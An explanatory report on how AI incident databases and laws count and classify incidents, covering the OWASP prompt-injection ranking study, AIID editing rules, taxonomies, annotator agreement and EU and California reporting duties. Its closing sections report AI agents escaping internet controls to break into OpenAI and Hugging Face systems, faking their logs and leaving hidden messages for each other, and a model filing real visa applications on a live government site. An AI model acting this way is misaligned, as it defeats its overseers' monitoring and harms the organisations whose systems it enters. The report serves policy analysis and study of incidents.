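OWASP's entry for prompt injection now covers cross-modal attacks, according to Invicti. If the study counted cross-modal bypass under the same entry, a political deepfake labeled as cross-modal bypass would raise the count for prompt injection, even though nobody had injected a prompt.

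Lambros and Wilson report that the classifier, which labels the records, puts too many of them under sensitive information disclosure, misinformation and cross-modal bypass. The first two are also at or near the top of the incident ranking.

The overlap also affects what the misinformation figure means. The OWASP document, as Invicti quotes it, cites the incident record as evidence that a model's wrong answers lead to wrong actions more often than voters assume. But Lambros and Wilson attribute the high count largely to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. People create these deliberately, so they are not evidence that a model's unintended errors, such as a coding assistant's, are causing damage.

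Their explanation also fits the data poorly. They attribute the 863 records under weaponised abuse to a broad definition that includes disinformation and deepfakes. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 labelled records, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which rarely describe deepfakes. Some of these may be mislabelled software flaws.

### How reliable are the labels?

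The classifier's precision ranges from 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses to 93% for prompt injection and supply chain. It is 44% for cross-modal bypass. It is 31% for hidden context exposure, partly because attackers often uncover a system's hidden instructions to write a better injection, so both labels fit.

The 33% figure for attacks through fine-tuning is based on a single record. The model's starting assumption is equivalent to one correct label and one incorrect label. The reviewer checked one record and found it mislabelled, so one label in three counts as correct. The 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%, and Lambros and Wilson say the estimate means almost nothing.

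All 323 direct precision checks used records from the vulnerability databases. Nobody measured precision for the 342 harm records, so the model uses an average of 50% and allows for any value. Misinformation's high rank among incidents depends heavily on the unchecked labels in these harm records.

One reviewer, the project's author, labelled 1,200 records to create an answer key. For each record, the reviewer chose a label from the text alone, then looked at the three models' votes and made a final decision. Lambros and Wilson argue that the blind first step keeps the models' mistakes out of the key. But the blind label differed from the models' consensus in about 900 records (75%), and the final label differed in only 553, so the reviewer must have switched to the models' answer in about 350 cases after seeing it. Many of these changes may have been improvements, but without a second reviewer,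 nobody can tell how many were made out of deference to the models.

Lambros and Wilson also applied the categories to 46 incidents involving AI agents that another OWASP group had collected and labelled. They reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. This low agreement is better evidence that the categories are hard to apply consistently, although Lambros and Wilson present it as modest corroboration.

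Lambros and Wilson were checking their own project. Lambros co-leads the OWASP list, and Wilson founded it and is also chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. Constantin advises readers to keep both of Wilson's roles in mind when reading his commentary on the list. The study has also had no independent statistical review. Still, Lambros and Wilson disclose these limits, call the study exploratory, and report a main result that is unfavorable to their list.

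### Two contradictions in the method

Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get large upward corrections, which is possible only if recall is even lower than precision. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly say that a category with 30% precision appears to contain more incidents than it does.

Recall among the harm records may be that low. For 16 of the 20 categories, the researchers had no direct measurement of recall and assumed that the classifier finds roughly 1% of the true cases. With the assumed precision of 50%, each harm record would represent about 50 incidents, and 20 records would represent about 1,000. The actual model uses a range of values, so its multiplier would differ, but an untested assumption could still change a category's rank considerably. If misinformation is one of the 16, this assumption could be much of the reason it ranks second.

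The paper doesn't show the raw and corrected counts for the low-precision categories side by side, so it's unclear whether those categories really went up. For vector and embedding weaknesses, the answer wouldn't change the list, because the vote alone decided their position.

The other contradiction concerns records that fit none of the 20 categories. The three models placed 2,394 records, or 36% of the labelled collection, out of scope. Later in the paper, Lambros and Wilson state that the classifier behind the ranking never labels a record out of scope, so it assigns a category even to the roughly 38% of records in the answer key that belong in none.

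Both statements could be true if two classifiers labelled the collection. The researchers published one file with a category for each of the 6,639 records and another with the three models' votes for 6,142 of them. They also tested the same three models as alternatives to the classifier behind the ranking, which suggests that the ranking came from a different classifier. However, they describe the three-model vote as their classifier and never identify another, so this contradiction also remains unresolved. It matters because the raw counts may include more than 2,000 irrelevant records.

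Most of the 2,394 records are probably flaws in software that has nothing to do with language models, although Lambros and Wilson describe them as real harms from other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition that misidentifies people and hiring tools that discriminate. At most 342 can have come from the harm database, so at least 2,052 came from the vulnerability databases. The researchers had searched those databases for AI-related keywords, which also returned flaws in unrelated software.

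### Would a better classifier change the ranking?

Lambros and Wilson had four models relabel the records in the answer key. They decided beforehand that a model could win only if its balanced accuracy (its average recall across the categories) beat the existing classifier's by a statistically significant margin.

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing classifier | 0.863 |
| Llama 405B | 0.744 |
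| Qwen 235B | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 |
| Mistral Large | 0.691 |

None of the four newer models beat the existing classifier overall. The existing classifier's ranking of the categories also had a correlation of 0.918 with the ranking from the human labels, where 1 would mean an identical order. The newer models were clearly better only at spotting out-of-scope records. One of them found 49% of these, while the existing classifier found none.

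The four models that Lambros and Wilson call "frontier" date from 2024 or 2025, so the test can't show how the best models of late 2026 would label the records.

The test supports the stability of the incident ranking, although they conclude from it that the expert ranking is robust. A new classifier can only change the incident ranking, because the practitioners' votes don't depend on how the records are labelled. If the incident ranking is reliable, its disagreement with the experts is harder to dismiss as a labelling problem.

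### The case for letting experts lead

Lambros and Wilson argue that expert judgment should outweigh incident counts when a threat is new. Public databases hold almost no cases of persistent memory poisoning or attacks through MCP tools, because developers have only recently started to build systems with these features. This is a good argument, since OWASP would warn people too late if it waited for a long record of harm. However, OWASP gave neither threat its own entry, so the argument does little to justify the ranking it published.

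Prompt injection's first-place ranking needs a different justification because it is one of the oldest known attacks on language models. According to the OWASP document quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, security teams work so hard to prevent it that few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure spending on defence or the number of attacks that defences stopped. A high count would also have supported first place, so the count can't be used to test this explanation.

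Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, successful defence is a less likely explanation for the low count, though limits on what a model can do after a successful injection may still prevent damage.

Labelling and reporting rules could lower the count even if defences haven't improved. When each incident gets only one label, an injection that leaks private data may be counted as sensitive information disclosure. Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text usually get no CVE number, and OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers. The study can't separate these effects from those of security teams' work.

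The two rankings would still disagree somewhat even with perfect records, because practitioners scored the categories for importance, while the incident ranking measures how often each one appears. A practitioner could reasonably rank a rare attack that exposes a whole company's files above a common flaw that wastes a little computing time. The study gives a record of either one the same weight, so it can't show whether such a choice is right.

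## How do incident databases decide what is one incident and what kind it is?

Lambros and Wilson counted each database record as one incident, but in the AIID, human editors first have to decide which events share a record. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the editors' rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* and last revised them on October 1.

Editors attach later reports about the same event to the existing incident, even if those reports concern a lawsuit or an official investigation. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later looks into it, the AIID has one incident with two reports.

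Editors record a new incident only if an AI system contributed to a specific event that involved harm or near harm. To judge the AI's role, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot moving dangerously counts as an incident if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

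Suppose a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. The AIID would record this as an incident, but under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard unless the customer had already suffered some harm.

In the AIID, an "issue" is a problem that hasn't yet led to an event. Demonstrations by security researchers usually count as issues, so EchoLeak would normally be one, although it has a CVE number.

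### When is a repeated failure a new incident?

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) had received about Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The database's editors held the reports back because none documented a case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian.

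One documented case would have been enough to create an incident, but the editors also had to decide how to record further cases like it. Each new incident takes an editor's time and adds work for the people who investigate and classify it. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed "variants", which are events with the same AI system, the same causes and similar harms as a known incident. Under their numbering scheme, AIID:100.3 would be the third variant of incident 100. A count of incidents would include the checkpoint system once, however many people it misidentified.

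The database editors wanted to treat chatbots and image generators the same way, by grouping later cases under the first similar incident. This keeps the workload manageable, but it makes the number of incidents a poor measure of how often a popular system fails.

Editors have considerable discretion over variants, so two editors who follow the guide conscientiously could reach different totals. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the events, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the two as "related incidents" instead, which count separately. Editors may also create a new incident if a variant would hide differences in who was involved, where it happened or how institutions responded.

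### Harm spread over years or across a population

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe the cases they and their fellow editors found hardest. One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Nobody could establish exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and it is hard to say whether or when the harm ended.

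The AIID records the whole scandal as one incident. It could have recorded one for each family, and those incidents would have outnumbered all the others in the database. For long-running harm, editors use the date harm first occurred, if they can find it. A graph of incidents by year therefore shows several years of damage as a single event in the first year.

Editors sometimes cannot separate events into distinct incidents using the available reporting. One AIID incident, for example, covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. According to Paeth and colleagues, reports of such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart.

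Harm to society as a whole is even harder to classify. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to viewers who already doubted an election's legitimacy. It's unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the editors recorded an incident because they considered the effect on political debate harmful in itself. Under the 2026 guide, a source that presents only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, supports recording an issue rather than an incident, so the editors might not record an incident from a similar study of YouTube today.

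More information wouldn't settle every case, because no one can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues accept that this may be impossible to determine even if companies have to report everything they know.

### One scam campaign, many possible counts

In a hypothetical case, a gang uses one video tool to make deepfakes of a famous doctor recommending a fake investment. The videos circulate in five countries for three months. The gang defrauds 200 people, and newspapers publish 60 stories, two of which describe one victim's experience in detail.

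| What counts as one | Total |
|---|---|
| The whole campaign | 1 |
| The campaign, and each of the two well-documented victims | 3 |
| The campaign in each country | 5 |
| Each news story | 60 |
| Each victim | 200 |

The AIID's rules could support any of the first three totals. A coordinated campaign can count as one incident if the people, tools, targets and aim are the same throughout. Separate incidents are usually better if sources independently document different victims, dates or countries.

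Since the October revision, the guide has also explicitly allowed editors to record a campaign and one of its parts as two incidents, and to attach the same report to both. The AIID already had incidents for broad Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. A separate record makes the Zelenska video easier to find, but it leads to double-counting when someone adds up incidents. The guide limits this by telling editors not to create a record for every post or target.

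The variant rule doesn't help much with scams because it requires the AI system to be the same, and news stories often don't identify the system. If a second gang copies the doctor scam with an unknown tool, the guide favours a separate incident. The rule meant to control repetition is therefore weakest for a kind of event that criminals can repeat very easily. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for a NIST workshop, McGregor (2026) warned that deliberate misuse of AI is "approaching an infinity".

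This affects rankings. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, "malicious actors" is the risk domain with the most AIID incidents, followed by failures and limitations of AI systems. According to MIT, the vast majority of the malicious-actor incidents involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems in the database is to generate deepfake videos.

Suppose a database has 40 fraud incidents and 30 system failures. If 20 of the fraud incidents belong to five campaigns and the editors merge each campaign into one incident, the fraud count falls to 25 and system failures become the largest category, even though the database still covers the same scams.

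### Clustered news and a wider repository

The OECD monitor relies on clusters of news stories instead of editors assessing each event. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a near-real-time collection drawn from news around the world. Clustering makes this pace possible because nobody has to read every article before it appears in the monitor.

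Grouping stories by similarity can put two different scams in one cluster because they use the same celebrity and wording. It can also put stories about a crash and the trial two years later in separate clusters, although an AIID editor would attach both to one incident. The number of entries would also depend on how journalists covered a scam. In the doctor example, the monitor might have one entry if every newspaper ran the same agency story, or five if each wrote about local victims.

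The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository has a wider scope than the AIID. It includes algorithms and automated systems that the AIID might not consider AI, so an accounting program that produced false evidence of theft could qualify. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires an event to become public and covers events that only "potentially" cause harm. The AIID would classify some potentially harmful events as issues rather than incidents.

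Popchanovska and colleagues imported entries from all three collections and took one news article for each. They then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, list what companies, courts and others had done in response.

| Repository | Entries imported | Entries with no response found |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,200 | 64 (5%) |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 | 260 (18%) |
| OECD monitor | 7,027 | 2,479 (35%) |

The OECD monitor had almost six times as many entries as the AIID. These totals cover whole collections rather than a common period, so they don't show that the monitor finds six times as many incidents in a given year. They also don't show that it finds more harm. The model returned "no mitigation taken" if an article mentioned no response or didn't describe an AI incident, so the monitor's high share of that label may mean that it contains more hazards, more brief articles or more entries that an AIID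 editor would have rejected.

The three repositories have 9,705 entries in total but cover fewer separate events, because the same event can appear in all three. Popchanovska and colleagues didn't remove these duplicates, and they note that one repository may occasionally list an event twice.

Part of the gap also comes from where each repository gets its reports. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, found that more than 99% of the AIID's reports were in English. They also compared the AIID with AIAAIC and found a steep rise in both but very different totals, which they attribute to different definitions and collection methods. Google, Facebook and Amazon were among the most reported companies in the AIID, and McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, gives as a major reason that people at organisations linked to the AIID had supplied much of the early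 data.

### Why the AIID has several taxonomies

Once the editors have created an incident, the AIID doesn't give it one official classification. McGregor argued in 2021 that people can reasonably classify the same incident differently, so the database should host several taxonomies and let readers choose.

The policy institute CSET supplied the first taxonomy, and students at Georgetown University applied it. The taxonomy's second edition focuses on harm, which it counts as tangible only if an outsider can observe and verify it. It classes discrimination, harmful content and violations of rights as intangible. One incident can involve both kinds of harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families lost money and also faced discrimination, because the algorithm treated a second nationality as a sign of fraud.

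The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers what a system was for, which technology it used and why it failed. Public reports rarely contain all of this, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and record the text that supports it. GMF doesn't suit every incident. A deepfake tool that produces a convincing fake has worked as intended, so there may be no technical failure to classify.

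MIT has two taxonomies, one for cause and one for domain. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release. MIT classifies about half of the incidents as intentional and only 2% as occurring before release. The domain taxonomy has seven broad areas of risk, including malicious actors and system failures.

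| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Who applied it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first edition | Harm, system and circumstances | People | About 100 incidents |
| CSET, second edition | Mainly harm | People | 214 of more than 750 incidents in 2024 |
| GMF | Goals, methods and technical failures | People | 188 of more than 750 incidents in 2024 |
| MIT | Cause and domain | A language model | The full database in April 2025 |

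According to figures from Paeth and colleagues, annotators have applied CSET's second edition to less than 29% of the incidents in the database and GMF to about 25%. Statistics based on these labels therefore describe only the minority of incidents that annotators happened to reach, not AI incidents in general.

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to apply MIT's taxonomies to every incident in the database. Sidhu and colleagues later stated that nobody had applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the full database, which fits the CSET and GMF labels but not MIT's. In Mylius's program, a Claude model first summarises the reports and chooses the cause and domain. The model then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step, using only structured facts, because comments in the original reports had led to errors.

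Full coverage came with some loss of accuracy. In spot-checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Differences were more common in categories that depend on the wording of reports than in those based on something measurable. He called the results illustrative, and MIT still advises readers to treat trends in the data as indicative.

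### Thirteen overlapping types of harm

The MIT tracker also rates every incident for 13 types of harm. Ten come from CSET's work and cover tangible harm (injury or death, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment) and intangible harm (toxic content, discrimination, invasions of privacy, and violations of people's rights or democratic norms).

The other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each type has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

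MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* states that counts overlap across these categories because one incident can cause several types of harm. The fake doctor's victims lose money, may suffer psychologically and come away with false beliefs about a real person, so one campaign could appear under financial, psychological and epistemic harm. Adding the three totals would count it three times, in addition to any double-counting from separate records for the campaign and its victims.

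The lowest level, "negligible", can also mislead readers because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, which would mean 17,758 ratings, and most of them could be for types of harm that nobody reported. A chart of incidents by type of harm makes sense only if it leaves out the lowest level or shows it separately.

Besides having overlaps, the scale misses harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses, because it rates individual incidents. A low total for that kind of harm wouldn't mean the harm is rare.

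### How often do people choose the same label?

If two people often choose different labels for the same incident, a difference between two categories may only reflect who labelled the incidents. CSET tried to control this by having two annotators classify every incident independently. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, colleagues then reviewed the labels and checked a random selection before publication. The description gives no figure for how often the annotators agreed.

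Hoffmann and Frase report that the annotators agreed most consistently on deaths and disagreed more often on intangible harm. In one incident, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the game. Some people would call this a disappointment, and others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced such disagreements but didn't eliminate them, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

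Three other studies measured agreement:

| Study | Incidents labelled twice | Labels allowed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to AI incidents (Popchanovska and colleagues) | 300 | Up to 5 of 32 | 0.76 |
| Outages of an AI service (Ranganathan and colleagues) | 31 | 1 of 4 | 0.89 |
| Failures of AI products (Bajaj) | 20 | 1 of 6 | 1.00 |

Popchanovska and colleagues had two annotators label 300 records by the type of response to the incident, such as an investigation or a lawsuit. Neither annotator saw the other's choices or the language model's. The researchers chose the sample so that it would include rare categories. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number of different labels they used between them. If one person chooses A, B and C and the other chooses B, C and D, they share two of four labels and the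 index is 0.5.

The annotators shared 931 of 1,417 labels, an index of 0.66, and chose exactly the same set for only 81 records (27%). Kappa looks better because it also gives credit for categories that both people left out. Labelling 300 records with 32 categories took 9,600 yes-or-no decisions, and the annotators agreed on about 95% of them. The 27% figure is the more useful warning for someone checking whether a particular record is correctly labelled.

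Agreement also varied widely by category. Kappa was only 0.17 for measures against conflicts of interest, so a count of these measures would depend heavily on the annotator.

The language model's labels were closer to each annotator's than the annotators' labels were to each other, with Jaccard indices of 0.76 and 0.81. Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that its labels are good enough for totals over thousands of records, which is reasonable for common categories. However, the annotators worked from lists of actions that the same model had extracted, not from the original articles, so they could agree with its label for an action that the article described differently. When the researchers had another model compare a sample of those lists with the articles, it rated 87% of the statements faithful.

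Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious outages of a Microsoft service that runs AI models. Two people tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the outages, settled their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 outages each. A second round of labels for 31 of the outages gave a kappa of 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00).

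The researchers reported raw agreement of about 90%. Since roughly 60% of the outages fall into one category, a kappa of 0.89 implies slightly higher agreement, probably 29 of 31. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.83, so the second decimal place means very little.

The perfect score comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026). An engineer at Meta labelled 20 incidents using only descriptions and category definitions, without seeing Bajaj's labels, and matched all of them. Bajaj discloses that the engineer also wrote a related paper that *Evaluation Blindness* cites. Someone who already thinks about AI failures in a similar way may agree more often than an outsider would. The sample is also very small. Two people who agree 86% of the time would still match on all 20 incidents in about one sample in twenty.

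### What raises agreement?

The two studies with the highest agreement had few categories and allowed only one label per incident, which leaves fewer ways to disagree. Ranganathan and colleagues also labeled outages with several causes by the cause mentioned first in the incident summary. Without such a rule, two engineers who fully understood an outage could still choose different labels.

Better evidence probably helped too. The Microsoft engineers had logs and written investigations of each outage, while people who label public incidents often work from a news story with few technical details. The subject also matters, as CSET's experience with deaths and emotional distress shows. None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 0.76 and 1.00 comes from the categories, the people or the evidence.

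This makes it risky to assume that a higher kappa means a better taxonomy. A database could raise its kappa by merging 32 categories into four, but its users would then know less about each incident.

### Why agreement doesn't make a category valid

A category is valid if it captures what its users think it does. Two people can apply a bad rule in the same way. At Microsoft, both would choose the cause that appears first in the summary. If engineers tend to mention the visible symptom first, such as a timeout, both labellers will blame the software that runs the model even when faulty hardware caused the timeout. Kappa would be high, and the company might pay for the wrong repair.

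In two incidents in Bajaj's sample, an AI made up legal information. The model's error fits one category, and the legal liability that resulted fits another. Both labellers categorised the incidents by the result. If both had chosen the cause, kappa would still have been 1.00, but the lead of "safety and compliance" over "integration" among the real incidents would have shrunk from three incidents to one. The labellers' agreement shows that they made the same choice, even though the categories overlap.

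High agreement on the type of failure also doesn't show that an incident belongs in the collection. Bajaj's dataset includes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Two labellers could easily agree on what went wrong with Horizon, but the AIID's definition of AI would probably exclude it because it was conventional software.

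Low agreement can also mislead, because a harm can be real even when annotators disagree about it. People find it harder to agree on psychological harm than on deaths because nobody can observe it directly. If a database dropped every category on which its annotators disagreed, its kappa would go up, but it might stop counting the victims of a humiliating deepfake.

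## Which AI incidents must be reported to governments?

A company that reports an AI incident to a government has to apply a legal definition, while editors of a public database can change their rules when a case doesn't fit. In July 2025, only China and the EU required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed a reporting law covering the most capable models that September, and the final version of New York's followed in 2026.

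### What the definitions require

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is not legally binding, but it covers much the same kinds of harm as the EU's definition of a "serious incident". The EU's threshold is higher, because damage to property must be serious and disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. If an AI system shut down a power station for two hours, that would be an incident under the OECD's definition but probably not a serious incident under the EU's.

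California's "critical safety incident" covers only frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The definition refers to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. It also refers to catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

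| Definition | Event | Must harm occur? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | None |
| OECD hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident | No | None |
| EU serious incident | Death | Yes | 10 days |
| EU serious incident | Serious harm to a person's health | Yes | 15 days |
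| EU serious incident | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| EU serious incident | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | The breach must occur, but nobody has to show further injury | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
| EU serious incident | Serious harm to property or the environment | Yes | 15 days |
| California critical safety incident | Theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury | Yes | 15 days |
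| California critical safety incident | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | Yes | 15 days |
| California critical safety incident | Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Yes | 15 days |
| California critical safety incident | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No | 15 days |

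If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Deception is therefore the only event that a developer must report to California before anyone is hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to limit some categories to events that result in harm. New York adopted California's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues note replaced an earlier one tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

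An event can fit several of the EU's categories, and the choice of category affects the reporting deadline. If an AI system permanently disables part of a power grid and a patient on a ventilator dies, the company has ten days to report the death but only two to report the disruption. A compliance officer who files the event as a death, because that is the worst outcome, could report the disruption eight days late.

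### Which duties are in force?

The EU deadlines in the table come from Article 73 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and law enforcement. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties for these systems. According to the National Law Review, the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) concludes that the reporting rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

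Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The law firm Steptoe confirms that the July amendments did not suspend this duty, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

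Article 55 doesn't set a number of days for reporting. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and other developers signed in 2025, sets deadlines much like those for high-risk systems. It also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, a type of incident that the Act's definition of "serious incident" doesn't mention.

California's reporting duty is also in force. Developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and their reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, so outsiders will see how many incidents it reviewed but not which events it counted.

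### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the research systems of OpenAI and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a serious breach with limited immediate consequences.

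On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told California legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI. The table below compares the breach with the wording of each definition. Its answers are interpretations of the texts, not official rulings.

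| Legal category | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| California: stolen or altered weights | No, because nobody died or was injured |
| California: catastrophic harm | No, because the known damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| California: loss of control | No. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured |
| California: deception | Arguable |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No |
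| EU: critical infrastructure | No, because no power grid, hospital or similar system suffered irreversible disruption |
| EU: fundamental rights | Only if the agents' actions breached obligations such as those in EU privacy law |
| EU: property or the environment | Arguable, depending on whether a break-in to computer systems is serious harm to property |
| OECD incident | Probably, because harm to property doesn't have to be serious |
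| OECD hazard | Yes, if it doesn't already count as an incident |

The breach falls outside California's category for loss of control because that category covers only incidents "causing death or bodily injury." Without that limit, the breach would almost certainly have qualified.

The deception category is harder to rule out. The agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI models. Faking logs looks like an attempt to get around the developer's monitoring. California's law has an exception for evaluations, but it covers only deception, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception may not apply. Mission Local describes a broader exception that covers any event during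 an evaluation.

The remaining requirement is that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of that risk. But there is no sign that this breach could have hurt more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Someone who thinks the same behaviour could have occurred inside a hospital network might say that it did show such a risk. Snow's conclusion is reasonable, but the law can also be read the other way. METR published its findings about two weeks after he spoke.

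The office could revise its view, but the law makes it harder to revise the definition of a critical safety incident. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." However, the yearly review that the law requires covers the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers who make them, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

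California's attorney general announced an investigation into OpenAI even though the incident fell below the threshold. But if the Office of Emergency Services keeps its interpretation, its first yearly summary won't count the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### Did the EU require a report?

OpenAI's decision to notify the EU doesn't prove that it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be. The Code of Practice supports their view of the breach, because its cybersecurity breach category fits much better than any outcome listed in the Act.

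Other lawyers doubt that the Act applies at all. It covers developers who place general-purpose models on the EU market, and OpenAI says much of the activity came from a research model that it used only internally, which may fall outside the Act. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If a company's unreleased model did the same thing alone, the argument that the company must report it would be weaker, even though the harm to the victim would be the same.

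The AI Office acted before that question was settled. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office considered the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal questions. The questions to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

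Two other incidents show how much an official count can depend on a company's choices. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used several public websites, including a disused German-language wiki, as a message board. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report (*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, The Brussels Times, 2026). But when Hennis compares the event with the Act's four groups of outcomes, he finds no obvious match (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and it is hard to call agents' messages on a disused wiki serious harm to property.

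The other incident is named after RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv also says the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A count of formal reports would therefore include the wiki incident but not the RubyGems one, and it wouldn't show whether the wiki incident was more serious.

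Companies have reasons to report unclear cases in the EU. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission takes the same position, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The possible EU fine is also large, while California's maximum penalty is $1 million, a small sum for a leading AI company. These incentives could produce more reports in Europe than in California even if both had the same incidents.

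### Visa applications and the US federal process

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a live State Department website. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

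On the known facts, the incident fits no California category, because nobody was hurt and the model isn't known to have deceived Anthropic. It doesn't match any of the EU's outcomes either. The federal government still reacted within days. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, though it is uncertain how binding that requirement is, because the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. At its first formal meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

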